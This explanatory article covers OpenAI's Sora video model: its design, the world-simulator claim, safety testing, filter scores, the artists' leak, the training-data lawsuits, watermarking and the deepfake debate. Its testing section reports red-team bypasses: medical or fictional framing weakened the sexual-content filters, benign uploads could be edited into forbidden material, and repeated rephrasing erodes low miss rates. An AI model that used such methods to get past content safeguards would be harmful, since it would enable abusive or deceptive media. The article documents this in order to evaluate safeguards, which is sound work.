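# OpenAI's Sora: the "world simulator" claim, the testing before release and the deepfake dispute

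## The February 2024 preview: how Sora makes video and what OpenAI claimed

Sora was a text-to-video model that turned a written description into a matching video up to a minute long. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, previewed it on 15 February 2024 and released a faster version to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December that year. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the Sora website and app, and 24 September for the interface for outside developers. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company might bring the model back.

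OpenAI published two documents on the day of the preview. The announcement page, *Sora*, showed sample videos and said that only safety testers and a number of artists, designers and filmmakers would get access for now. The technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlined the design and claimed, roughly, that a network trained to produce video will become a simulator of the physical world if it is made big enough. The plausibility of that claim depends partly on what Sora computes.

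### Compressing the video and cutting it up

Sora is a diffusion model. It was trained to remove noise from data, and it makes new video by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. The network that removes the noise is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, which processes a sequence of units and lets each unit draw information from every other. Ten seconds of 1280×720 video at 24 frames a second contain about 221 million pixels, far too many for a transformer to process as separate units.

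OpenAI therefore trained a separate compression network. Its encoder compresses a video in time, height and width into a much smaller block of numbers called a latent. Sora generates new latents, and a matching decoder turns them into pixels. The method comes from image generation. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) used an encoder that reduces a 256×256 colour picture from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. William Peebles later became one of the lead researchers on Sora, which is why this paper is the best available guide to Sora's internal design. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026).

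Sora then cuts the latent into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. Patches are Sora's equivalent of a language model's tokens, which are the words and word fragments of a text.

OpenAI published none of the sizes involved, so any count of patches rests on assumptions. Suppose the encoder compresses video 4 times in time and 8 times in each spatial direction, and each patch covers 2×2 points of the latent at a single moment. The 8 and the 2 are Peebles and Xie's figures for images; the 4 is just a plausible value. Then 240 frames become 60 time steps, 720 rows become 90 and, after cutting, 45, and 1280 columns become 160 and then 80:

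60 × 45 × 80 = 216,000 patches

A still image is a video with one frame, so it gives 1 × 45 × 80 = 3,600.

Longer videos take much more computation because of attention, the operation by which a transformer lets units exchange information. Full attention compares every patch with every patch, so N patches make N² pairs in each layer. Doubling the length of the video doubles the number of patches and quadruples the number of pairs, since (2N)² = 4N².

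| Video | Patches | Pairs per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 3,600 | 13 million |
| 10 seconds | 216,000 | 47 billion |
| 20 seconds | 432,000 | 187 billion |
| 60 seconds | 1,296,000 | 1.7 trillion |

The rest of the network's computation only doubles when the length doubles, so the total rises somewhat less than fourfold, though at these lengths attention would make up most of it. According to the review *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation* (2024), the quadratic growth in attention's computation is why diffusion transformers typically need more computation to train. It is unknown whether Sora compared all the pairs, because engineers have ways of restricting attention and OpenAI did not say whether it used any.

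### Adding noise and taking it away

In training, the patches of a real video get mixed with random noise:

xₜ = aₜx₀ + sₜe

Here x₀ stands for the clean patches, e for noise drawn from a bell curve, and t for the noise level. The factor aₜ sets how much of the video remains, and sₜ sets how much noise is added. In Peebles and Xie's version, the squares of the two factors add up to one, and t runs to 1,000. At the last level, aₜ is about 0.006, so practically nothing of the picture remains.

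The transformer, written f below, receives the noisy patches, the noise level and the text c, and has to recover the clean patches. The usual training loss is the squared error:

L = ‖f(xₜ, t, c) − x₀‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted patches and the true clean ones. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible on average, over many videos, noise levels and draws of noise. OpenAI said only that Sora learns to predict the original "clean" patches, so the squared error is an assumption, though a safe one.

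Peebles and Xie had their network predict the noise e instead of the clean patches x₀. Since aₜ and sₜ are known, either estimate can be computed from the other using x₀ = (xₜ − sₜe)/aₜ. The squared error in x₀ is (sₜ/aₜ)² times the squared error in e, so the choice mainly changes how much weight training gives the noisiest examples.

To make a new video, Sora starts from a grid of patches of pure noise. The network predicts the clean patches, the sampling procedure moves the grid a little way towards that prediction, and the cycle repeats. A single large step would produce a blur, because the prediction from pure noise with the smallest squared error is an average of everything the caption could describe. Small steps allow one particular video to take shape. Peebles and Xie used 250 steps to measure their results; OpenAI did not say how many Sora uses. Finally, the decoder turns the finished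 latent into pixels.

Sora generates all the frames of a clip together. On its announcement page, OpenAI credited this "foresight of many frames at a time" with keeping a subject the same while it is briefly out of view. It also makes Sora an unusual simulator, because ordinary ones, such as weather models, compute the next state from the present one. In Sora, the last second of a clip can shape the first as easily as the reverse, and OpenAI showed three clips extended backward in time, with different beginnings and the same ending. So if a dog walks behind a wall and the same dog comes out, the network had both ends of the clip available while it filled in the middle. It may still have learned something about dogs and walls to do that, but the reappearance is weaker evidence of such learning than it would be in a system that had to carry the dog forward in time.

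### What the transformer replaced

Before Peebles and Xie, the standard denoiser in image diffusion was the U-Net, a convolutional network. Convolution computes each point of its output from a small neighbourhood of the input, using the same filter everywhere, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. Designers added some attention layers, but only at the lower resolutions. Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a nearly standard transformer that operates on latent patches. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that each patch carries a code for its position, and the network must learn all other spatial structure from data.

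They trained twelve such models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using four network sizes and three patch sizes. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Models that used more computation per pass scored better, whether the extra went into a bigger network or into smaller and therefore more numerous patches. The largest model reached 2.27 on 256×256 images, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model. Extra denoising steps could not make up for a small network. A smaller model running 1,000 steps used five times the computation of a larger one running 128, and still scored worse.

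This is good evidence that diffusion transformers improve with scale, which is what OpenAI was betting on. But the improvement was in how closely the images resembled ImageNet photographs, and the experiment did not test motion or physics.

OpenAI applied the diffusion transformer design to video. The newsletter item *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* called Sora an early example and pointed to another recent paper that took the same approach. By August 2026, *Generative Models* could describe diffusion transformers as a dominant family of generators.

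### Native sizes and better captions

Earlier video generators usually trained on clips cropped and trimmed to one format, say four seconds at 256×256. A transformer accepts sequences of any length, so OpenAI trained Sora on images and videos at their own durations, resolutions and shapes. The same model could then produce widescreen or vertical video, because the shape of the starting grid of noise sets the shape of the result. OpenAI also reported better framing than in a version trained on square crops, which sometimes left the subject half out of the picture. It showed sample videos from the two versions side by side but gave no count of how often either framed the subject badly.

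A text-to-video model learns what words mean from the captions on its training videos, and captions from the web are poor material. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes the problem for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Web captions leave out backgrounds, positions, numbers and colours, and many are advertisements or jokes. The caption for one picture of a bathtub, for example, was little more than the name of a plumbing shop.

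To address this, they trained a model to write new captions. It was a language model that also received a numerical summary of the image, and they trained it further on a small set of long descriptions covering surroundings, style and any visible text. They then used it to recaption the whole dataset. In tests, image generators trained on 95% synthetic captions matched their prompts better than one trained on the original captions alone, and of the mixtures tried, the one with the most synthetic text did best. DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% synthetic captions and 5% human ones, which were included to stop the generator from adapting too closely to the captioner's habits, such as always opening with the same word.

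OpenAI applied the technique to every video in Sora's training set. It did not say whether it also used any of the original captions.

A model trained on the long descriptions that re-captioning produces does badly with the short prompts people type, so GPT, OpenAI's language model, first expands the user's prompt into a detailed caption for Sora to work from. In one of Betker and colleagues' examples for DALL-E 3, a prompt about a bird scaring a scarecrow becomes a paragraph with a sunlit field, tattered clothes and a straw hat. Some of the sensible detail in a Sora video may therefore come from GPT, and a well-arranged scene does not by itself prove what the video model has learned.

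### The world-simulator claim

OpenAI worded the text of the technical report more carefully than its title. It claimed that Sora can currently "simulate some aspects of people, animals and environments from the physical world", and listed four abilities in support.

One is 3D consistency, in which people and objects shift as they would in a three-dimensional space when the camera moves. Another is object permanence, meaning that things persist while hidden or out of the frame. OpenAI said Sora manages this "often, though not always". Actions also "sometimes" have simple, lasting effects, as when a painter's strokes stay on the canvas or a man leaves bite marks in a burger. If the prompt mentions the video game Minecraft, Sora produces footage in which a player moves about and the game world behaves accordingly.

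Minecraft is the most striking example on the list, but it is hard to interpret. Nobody is playing the game, because Sora generates both the player's moves and their consequences and takes no input after the prompt. By "world model", researchers usually mean an internal model of an environment that includes how the environment responds to actions. One would expect a good video generator trained on footage of the game to produce believable footage of it, and such footage is much weaker evidence of a world model than a playable game would be.

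OpenAI also wrote that these abilities appeared without any built-in assumptions about 3D or objects and are "purely phenomena of scale". The lack of built-in assumptions fits the design, since a plain transformer has no machinery for 3D or objects. Showing that the abilities come purely from scale would require comparing them across models trained with more and less computation. OpenAI did show clips from the same prompt and starting noise at successive points in training, and they visibly improve. But it reported no measure of permanence or 3D consistency at any of those points, and it had also changed the captions and the format of the data. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), its announcement of the successor model, OpenAI again attributed object permanence to more computation in training.

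OpenAI also made a prediction about future models. It first wrote that its results "suggest" that scaling video models is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". By the end of the report, it wrote that it believed Sora's abilities "demonstrate" the promise of that path. In both statements, the general-purpose simulator is still to be built. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who led the work, called Sora "the GPT-1 of video" in a talk covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the GPT-1 of video with plans to scale*. GPT-1 was a modest 2018 language model whose larger successors led to ChatGPT. The comparison explains their confidence, but the fact that language models became useful with scale does not settle whether video models will get physics right. In Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), a company spokesperson said the team would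 continue "world simulation research" for robotics.

OpenAI's claims on the announcement page were bolder and less consistent. The company wrote that the model understands how the things in a prompt "exist in the physical world", and two paragraphs later that the model "may not understand specific instances of cause and effect".

OpenAI acknowledged several of Sora's failures. The model did not simulate shattering glass correctly. Eating did not always change the food, so a person might bite a cookie and leave it whole. Objects appeared from nowhere, long clips lost coherence, and the model could confuse left and right or stray from a requested camera path. Outsiders found more errors in the samples OpenAI had chosen. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* noted that in a clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee, the rim of the cup leaves the frame and then rises out of the waves. Ten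 months later, OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) still said that the version it was releasing "often generates unrealistic physics".

OpenAI lists bite marks among both Sora's successes (the burger) and its failures (the cookie), which is consistent with a model that gets them right some of the time. OpenAI did not give a success rate for bite marks or for anything else. Its report contains no benchmark scores or measured comparisons with other video models, and it describes the evaluation as qualitative.

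OpenAI also left out the rest of the technical detail, stating that "Model and implementation details are not included". It did not give the number of parameters, the computation used in training, the compression factors, the patch size, the number of denoising steps or the way text enters the network. Nor did it give the amount or origin of the training data, and in December it named only broad kinds of data. Peebles and Xie had published nearly all the equivalent figures for their image models. OpenAI said that every video on the announcement page came directly from Sora without modification, but it did not say how many attempts each one took.

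## From preview to release: outside testers, artists and the training data

For almost ten months after the preview, only people OpenAI had picked could use Sora. Some were red-teamers, who try to make a system produce forbidden or harmful output so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Others were artists, designers and filmmakers, who used Sora for their own projects and gave the company feedback. Most of what outsiders know about this period is OpenAI's own account in the *Sora System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards that the company published on the day of the release.

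OpenAI had at least two reasons to wait. In March 2024, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora still needed too much computation to sell, and that the danger of misinformation in an election year would affect the launch (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI released Sora about a month after the American presidential election.

### The rounds of testing

In early 2024, red-teamers tried a version of Sora that had none of the safeguards planned for the product. This is a sensible first step because it shows what the model will produce without them. OpenAI described the testers as experts in areas such as misinformation, hateful content and bias, but published no separate results from this round.

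The artists' programme ran alongside the outside testing. Over nine months, more than 300 users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, an average of roughly 1,700 each.

From September into December, red-teamers in nine countries tested successive versions of the actual product, with its safeguards at various stages of completion, and examined more than 15,000 generated videos. OpenAI thanked twenty of these testers by name, along with the data company Scale AI. The artists had made over thirty requests for each video examined in this round, and OpenAI reused some of their prompts in its safety evaluations.

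The red-teamers found that a medical or fictional setting weakened the filters against sexual content. They also found that a user could upload something harmless and then turn it into forbidden material with Sora's editing tools. The second problem is harder to fix because checking the upload won't catch it. The system also has to check every later edit and the result.

In response, OpenAI added filters for sexual content, strengthened its checks on uploads and finished videos, and adjusted its blocked-word lists and filter thresholds. It did not say how many of the 15,000 videos broke its rules, or how many still did after the changes. Testing continued into December and Sora was released on December 9, so any fix made that month had at most nine days of outside testing.

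### The filters and their scores

The first filter came before training, when OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from the data. In the finished product, each request then went through several more:

- A classifier, meaning a program that sorts material into categories, examined the text and any uploaded image or video. Lists of blocked words caught some prompts outright.
- The rewriting step that expanded short prompts also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and was meant to avoid imitating living artists.
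- A customised version of GPT looked at the prompt, the uploads and the output together, since a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can add up to a harmful request. Video takes a while to generate, so this slower check cost the user no extra time.
- Image classifiers checked frames from the finished video, two per second for child safety and one per second for election deception. The system could block the video before the user saw it.

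OpenAI also limited Sora to adults, took reports from users and had people review some material.

The card gives the most detail about the classifier for spotting children. OpenAI's policy was to reject realistic images of children as starting material for a video, but to allow drawn or animated children in non-sexual content. It tested the classifier on 4,974 images:

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Accuracy in the card | Accuracy from the counts |
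|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

The accuracy figures in the two adult rows do not match the counts. The classifier correctly passed 1,334 of 1,370 realistic adults (97.37%) and 958 of 965 fictitious ones (99.27%). OpenAI evidently swapped the two percentages, apart from a rounding difference of a hundredth of a point. The error is small, but it overstates the classifier's accuracy on realistic adults, the category that matters to ordinary users. The classifier mistook real adults for children nearly four times as often as the printed figure implies.

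The classifier missed 34 realistic children, about 2%. It also wrongly flagged 323 of the 1,050 fictitious children, nearly a third, which accounted for most of its false alarms. A child-safety filter should probably err toward flagging too much. A more serious gap is that OpenAI did not break down its results by race, though it acknowledged that age classifiers can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups.

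OpenAI tested its safeguards against nudity and suggestive content on about 200 samples that broke its rules. Input checks stopped 97.25% of them and the whole system stopped 97.59%, so about five got through. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

Those two percentages differ by less than one sample in 200, so the checks on the finished video added almost nothing in this test. If they had caught even half of what reached them, the total would have been about 98.6%. Some of the prompts that got past the earlier checks might have produced harmless videos, which the later checks would have been right to pass, but OpenAI did not say. Still, the score is poor evidence that several layers are much safer than one.

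The election filter caught 98.23% of the deceptive prompts (its recall), and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were deceptive (its precision). The test used about 500 synthetic prompts, and precision depends heavily on how many of them were deceptive. OpenAI did not publish the counts, but both percentages are consistent with the filter catching 222 of 226 deceptive prompts and wrongly flagging 28 others.

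Real users would send a very different mix. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is deceptive and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would block 98 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the blocked prompts would be deceptive.

OpenAI wrote that it designed its evaluations to refine the safeguards and help set thresholds, and they are good enough for that. They can also show that the filters work on the kinds of request OpenAI thought to include. They are much less useful for predicting what happens when a determined user rephrases a request after every refusal, as the red-teamers did. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, the miss rate in the nudity test, a user would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI could penalise people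 who kept trying, so this is only a rough illustration of how a low miss rate can mislead.

OpenAI said it had also built evaluations for violence and self-harm, but the card has no scores for either. It also has no score for the filter against misuse of a real person's likeness, though that score would have been the most useful for judging the risk of deepfakes.

In the card, OpenAI also applies its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging whether a model creates serious new dangers. At the time, the framework covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI found no evidence of significant risk in any of these except persuasion, where it thought Sora could help with impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information). The other findings are easy to accept, since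 a video generator does not write malware or carry out tasks on a computer. On persuasion, OpenAI gave no risk level and reported no experiment on whether Sora's videos change people's minds. It listed its safeguards, including the blocks on public figures and the labelling of videos as AI-made.

### The artists' leak

On 26 November 2024, two weeks before the release, a group calling itself Sora PR Puppets opened Sora to the public without permission. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the group did this through Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Visitors could type a prompt and get a clip of up to ten seconds. "Leak" is slightly misleading, because the group had built a web page that used early testers' credentials to reach Sora, and nobody could download the model itself. According to Digital Trends, the page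 worked for about three hours. Data Phoenix reported that at least two of the people behind it belonged to the early-access programme.

The group posted an open letter addressed to "corporate AI overlords". PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) quoted its central charge that OpenAI had promised the artists a role as testers and creative partners, but was using them for "art washing", to tell the world that Sora was good for artists. The group objected to doing unpaid testing and publicity for the company. It also complained that OpenAI had to approve any Sora video before an artist could share it widely, and that only a few selected artists would get to screen their work.

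OpenAI rejected the accusations. In the statement covered by The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said that taking part was voluntary and that artists didn't have to give feedback or even use the tool. It said they only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details. It added that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritize. OpenAI then apparently cut off access for all the early users, including those not involved in the protest.

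The two sides disagree less about the facts than it first appears. OpenAI's own system card, published two weeks later, confirms that the artists' requests informed changes to the model's behaviour and supplied prompts for the safety evaluations, so the artists did do useful testing. They and OpenAI still disagree about whether free early access was fair payment for it, and whether voluntary work can be exploitative. The complaint about approval is stronger than the one about pay, because a company that controls which videos circulate will tend to get good publicity whatever the artists think.

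The number of artists who agreed is unclear. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) counted more than 600 signatures on the letter, about twice the number of users that OpenAI gave for the whole programme, so many of the signers must have been outside supporters. Other artists were happy to appear with Sora. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Stories* carried features on Minne Atairu, the animator Lyndon Barrois and Vallée Duhamel. These are promotional pages, though, and taking part in one doesn't show that an artist rejected the letter's argument.

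Marketing AI Institute slightly oversimplified the protest when it reported that the group objected to the treatment of testers and not to the technology. The letter also said that artists were not "training data", and Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction, a website that gives the protesters' side, asks why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs is not off limits to OpenAI.

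### The training data

The argument over training data had started in March, with Murati's Wall Street Journal interview. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, transcribed the exchange. Murati said OpenAI had used "publicly available data and licensed data". When asked whether that included YouTube videos, Murati replied, "I'm actually not sure about that", and was also unsure about Facebook and Instagram. Murati declined to discuss Shutterstock, the stock-image company, but later confirmed to the newspaper that Shutterstock videos were in the training set.

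In April, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, told Bloomberg that downloading video from the site would be a "clear violation" of its terms of service. He did not accuse OpenAI of doing so, and Fortune (2024) reported that he suggested the interviewers ask the company. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, did not answer when asked about it in May.

The system card that December was more specific, though not by much. It lists three categories of data:

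- "Select publicly available data", mostly from industry-standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls.
- Private data from partners, with Shutterstock and its video library Pond5 as the example, plus datasets that OpenAI commissioned.
- Human feedback from AI trainers, red-teamers and employees.

OpenAI did not name the public datasets it used or the websites it crawled, or say how much of the data came from each category. The only documented sources are therefore web material of unstated origin and licensed video from Shutterstock. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied using YouTube.

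The rest of the account of Sora's training data is inference, much of it from the videos Sora produced. Two days after the release, the technology site TechCrunch reported that Sora could make footage closely resembling well-known video games. Windows Central listed Super Mario Bros, Call of Duty, Counter-Strike and a 1990s Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles game among them. According to Futurism, TechCrunch also got videos of people who looked much like the streamers Auronplay and Pokimane, despite the rewriting step that was supposed to remove public figures' names. OpenAI's Minecraft clips from February had already suggested that the training data included game footage.

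This is good evidence that Sora was trained on a lot of game footage, because a model could hardly produce the look of a particular game from a short description alone. It is much weaker evidence of where the footage came from, since the generated clip would look the same whether the game appeared on YouTube, on the streaming site Twitch, in a trailer or in a research dataset. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, had a similar doubt about a plant in a Sora video. He could not tell whether it came from one of his own videos or was a coincidence (Tubefilter, 2026).

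The source of the training data matters legally. Everist (2024), in *Dorsey Partner Evan Everist Shares Insight into the Intersection of AI*, pointed out that a recording of someone playing a game has at least two layers of copyright: the developer's rights in the game and the player's rights in the video. A licence for the developer's rights would not cover the player's, or vice versa.

In April 2026 three YouTube creators sued OpenAI over Sora in a federal court in California. They are Ted Entertainment, which owns the h3h3 Productions channel, and the golf channels MrShortGame Golf and Golfholics. They hope to represent other creators across the country. Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* covered the case along with similar suits against Amazon and Apple.

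Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking through technical locks on copyrighted works, rather than on ordinary copyright infringement. YouTube streams its videos but hides and scrambles the address of the underlying file, and blocks computers that request too many. The creators allege that OpenAI got around these measures to download millions of videos. Relying on this section helps them because most YouTube videos have no copyright registration and, on their reading, the claim does not require one.

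The creators start their argument from OpenAI's phrase about "industry-standard" datasets. They name four large video datasets that they consider standard in the field: HowTo100M, HD-VILA-100M, HD-VG-130M and Panda-70M. Each is essentially a list of YouTube links and time codes without the video files, so anyone training on it has to fetch the videos from YouTube. The creators show that their own videos are on the lists. Panda-70M, for example, includes 155 videos from h3h3 Productions.

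The first step in the creators' argument, that OpenAI used these particular datasets, is the weakest. They allege it "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. As support, they note that two open-source projects to reproduce Sora trained on Panda-70M, and one of them also on HD-VG-130M. But those teams were choosing from public datasets, and OpenAI had other options. According to the complaint's footnotes, the Panda-70M paper also appeared on 29 February 2024, two weeks after OpenAI previewed Sora. The previewed model is therefore unlikely to have trained on that dataset, although the version released in December could have.

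Amazon made a similar objection in its own case, calling the allegations "entirely speculative" because the creators had not tied its video model to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. Judges have nevertheless let several of these cases go ahead. The same group of creators got past early challenges from Snap in August and Apple in October, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported that the judge in the ByteDance case found it plausible that the company had got around at least some of YouTube's protections. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, so none of these rulings establishes what any company downloaded.

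The case against OpenAI was before Judge Labson Freeman at the end of August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). There appears to have been no reported ruling since. If the case goes forward, the creators can demand OpenAI's internal records, which could contain the answer that Murati could not give.

A larger set of cases in New York, brought by authors and news publishers, may determine sooner whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported in November that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and would soon take up the question. A win there would help OpenAI but would not automatically end the Sora case, which is about how the company obtained the videos.

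## Release, deepfakes and closure: December 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024. Subscribers to Plus, the cheaper plan, could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, a low resolution, or fewer at 720p. The Pro plan allowed ten times as much use, longer clips and higher resolutions. No clip could run longer than 20 seconds, a third of the minute that OpenAI had promised in February. Business and university accounts did not include Sora, and nobody could use it in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI said it was working to expand access but did not explain why it had left those countries out.

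The most important restriction on deepfakes limited uploads. Sora could animate a photograph or continue a video. That is the obvious way to make a deepfake of a private person, because the model cannot reproduce an unknown face without a picture of it. OpenAI therefore let only a small group of early users upload images or videos of people. It banned pictures of minors from this pilot and promised to watch closely for abuse. Artists had said they valued the feature, and OpenAI planned to open it to more users as its safeguards improved.

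### How OpenAI marked Sora's videos

OpenAI did not expect its filters to stop every misleading video, so it also tried to make Sora's output traceable. Each file was to contain C2PA metadata, a signed record of its origin. Six companies, among them Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing this standard in 2021, and users may know it as Content Credentials. In outline, it works like this:

1. OpenAI's software writes a short record stating that the video came from Sora and that generative AI made it.
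2. It computes a hash of the video, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the data, and puts the hash in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only OpenAI holds.
4. It embeds the signed record in the video file, along with a certificate that names OpenAI and contains a matching public key.

To check the file, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key to test the signature and confirms that a recognised authority issued the certificate. If all three checks pass, nobody has changed the video or the record since OpenAI signed them.

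A forger can't change this metadata without breaking its signature, but anyone can delete it, so the label "tamperproof", which companies and journalists often use, is only half right. Once the metadata is deleted, the file is like the billions of videos that never had any. Valid metadata is therefore strong evidence that a video came from Sora, but its absence is almost no evidence either way.

Much of the deletion is probably not deliberate. A social media platform usually converts each uploaded video into new files of different sizes, and the record is lost unless the platform's software carries it over. The platform can't just copy the old record, because the new file has a different hash. It has to sign a new record that refers back to the original.

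The visible watermark is a much simpler measure, a moving logo that Sora put on its videos by default. Converting the file does not remove the logo because it is part of the picture. But artists in the early-access programme told OpenAI that it got in the way of their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it. That was reasonable for filmmakers, but it also let paying users download fakes without a visible watermark.

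OpenAI also built a reverse video search to help its investigators judge whether a clip came from Sora. It said only that the tool relies on "technical attributes" of the videos. Such tools generally store a numerical fingerprint of each video and look for one that closely matches the clip's. A fingerprint taken from the picture does not depend on any label in the file, so it should still work after the clip is converted to another format and perhaps after light cropping. OpenAI published no error rate, and nobody outside the company could use the tool.

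Suppose a subscriber asks for shaky phone footage of a flooded underpass, a prompt that breaks no rule. The subscriber downloads the clip without the watermark, so only the metadata identifies it as Sora's, and posts it with a caption claiming that it shows a real town that morning. The platform converts the file, which removes the metadata. Someone else then saves the clip and sends it to a group chat, with nothing in the picture or the file to show that Sora made it. A watermark would still be there unless somebody had cropped it or blurred it out. The reverse search could probably identify the clip with or without a watermark, but only if someone brought it to OpenAI and the company's staff decided to look.

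### The argument over whether this was enough

OpenAI defended the release as gradual, writing that it was introducing the technology now "to give society time to explore its possibilities" and to develop norms and safeguards before video generators got better. It also argued that harm often depends on context. The same protest scene could be used in a film or presented as news by a propagandist, and a filter that examines only the prompt and the video can't distinguish the two uses. OpenAI concluded that trying to prevent every such misuse was neither practical nor advisable, and this was its main reason for investing in provenance.

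Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, was not convinced that the measures would be enough. Three days after the release, he welcomed the metadata and the reverse search as "an important start" but listed gaps in them (Gregory, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*). WITNESS had run a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes for eighteen months and had found that the victims include private individuals and minor public figures, who are not famous enough for a model's developer to put them on a list of protected names.

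Gregory also thought OpenAI's testers had focused too much on forbidden content. A deceptive video may contain nothing forbidden and still persuade people through its style, since viewers tend to trust shaky, handheld footage. WITNESS had raised this with OpenAI, which did not invite the group to join the red-teaming. He worried too that Sora could extend a real photograph into a video of events that never happened.

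Gregory and OpenAI agreed that context matters but differed over who should have the means to recover it. Gregory wanted journalists, civil society groups and the public to have tools for spotting fakes, but OpenAI let only its own staff use the tool most likely to work on a reposted clip. Gregory conceded that Sora was still too poor at human movement to produce very believable protest footage, though he expected that to change.

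Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, thought the alarm about political deepfakes was overstated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They sorted the cases by whether the maker intended to deceive, and estimated what similar material would have cost without AI.

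Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates had translated speeches, for instance, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 were deceptive, but an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by misrepresenting real footage, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one in the American election. They argued that misinformation is limited mainly by demand, because people accept even crude fakes that fit what they already believe.

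The study is useful evidence about 2024, but it has limits. A database of known cases leaves out undetected fakes. A few hundred dollars is a small sum for one video, but the total would be large for someone making a thousand. Sora was not on general release until after the American election, so the study covers older tools. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside sexual deepfakes and the "liar's dividend", the advantage that powerful people gain when they can dismiss real footage as fake. They also corrected the essay's original claim that most of the uses were not deceptive. Exactly half were not (39 of 78), or 39 of 74 if four financial scams are excluded.

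Other researchers mostly agreed about the outcome of 2024 but disagreed about the reasons. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that AI had not driven two of the campaign's biggest falsehoods, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. The same article quoted a researcher who thought deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up partisan hostility. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes the restraint partly to legal and reputational risk, which leads influencers and political consultants to make their use of AI obvious or flattering. If that is right, the 2024 record is less reassuring about anonymous accounts, whose operators have no reputation to lose.

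### Sora 2 and its app

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which added sound, along with an iPhone app built around a feed of short AI videos. The app had a million downloads within five days. OpenAI had previously allowed putting real people into videos only in a small pilot, but the app let users in general do so through a feature called "cameos" and later "characters". Users record a short video of their own face, and the app can then insert them into generated scenes (The Washington Post, 2025).

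OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that users would decide who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even another user's draft. This was a better check on consent than in the 2024 pilot, when OpenAI's rules merely required testers to have the permission of anyone whose picture they uploaded. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) adds that the launch version blocked depictions of all other real people, as well as uploaded videos and uploaded images showing a realistic person. The card gives no results from the pilot, so outsiders could not judge what OpenAI had learned from it.

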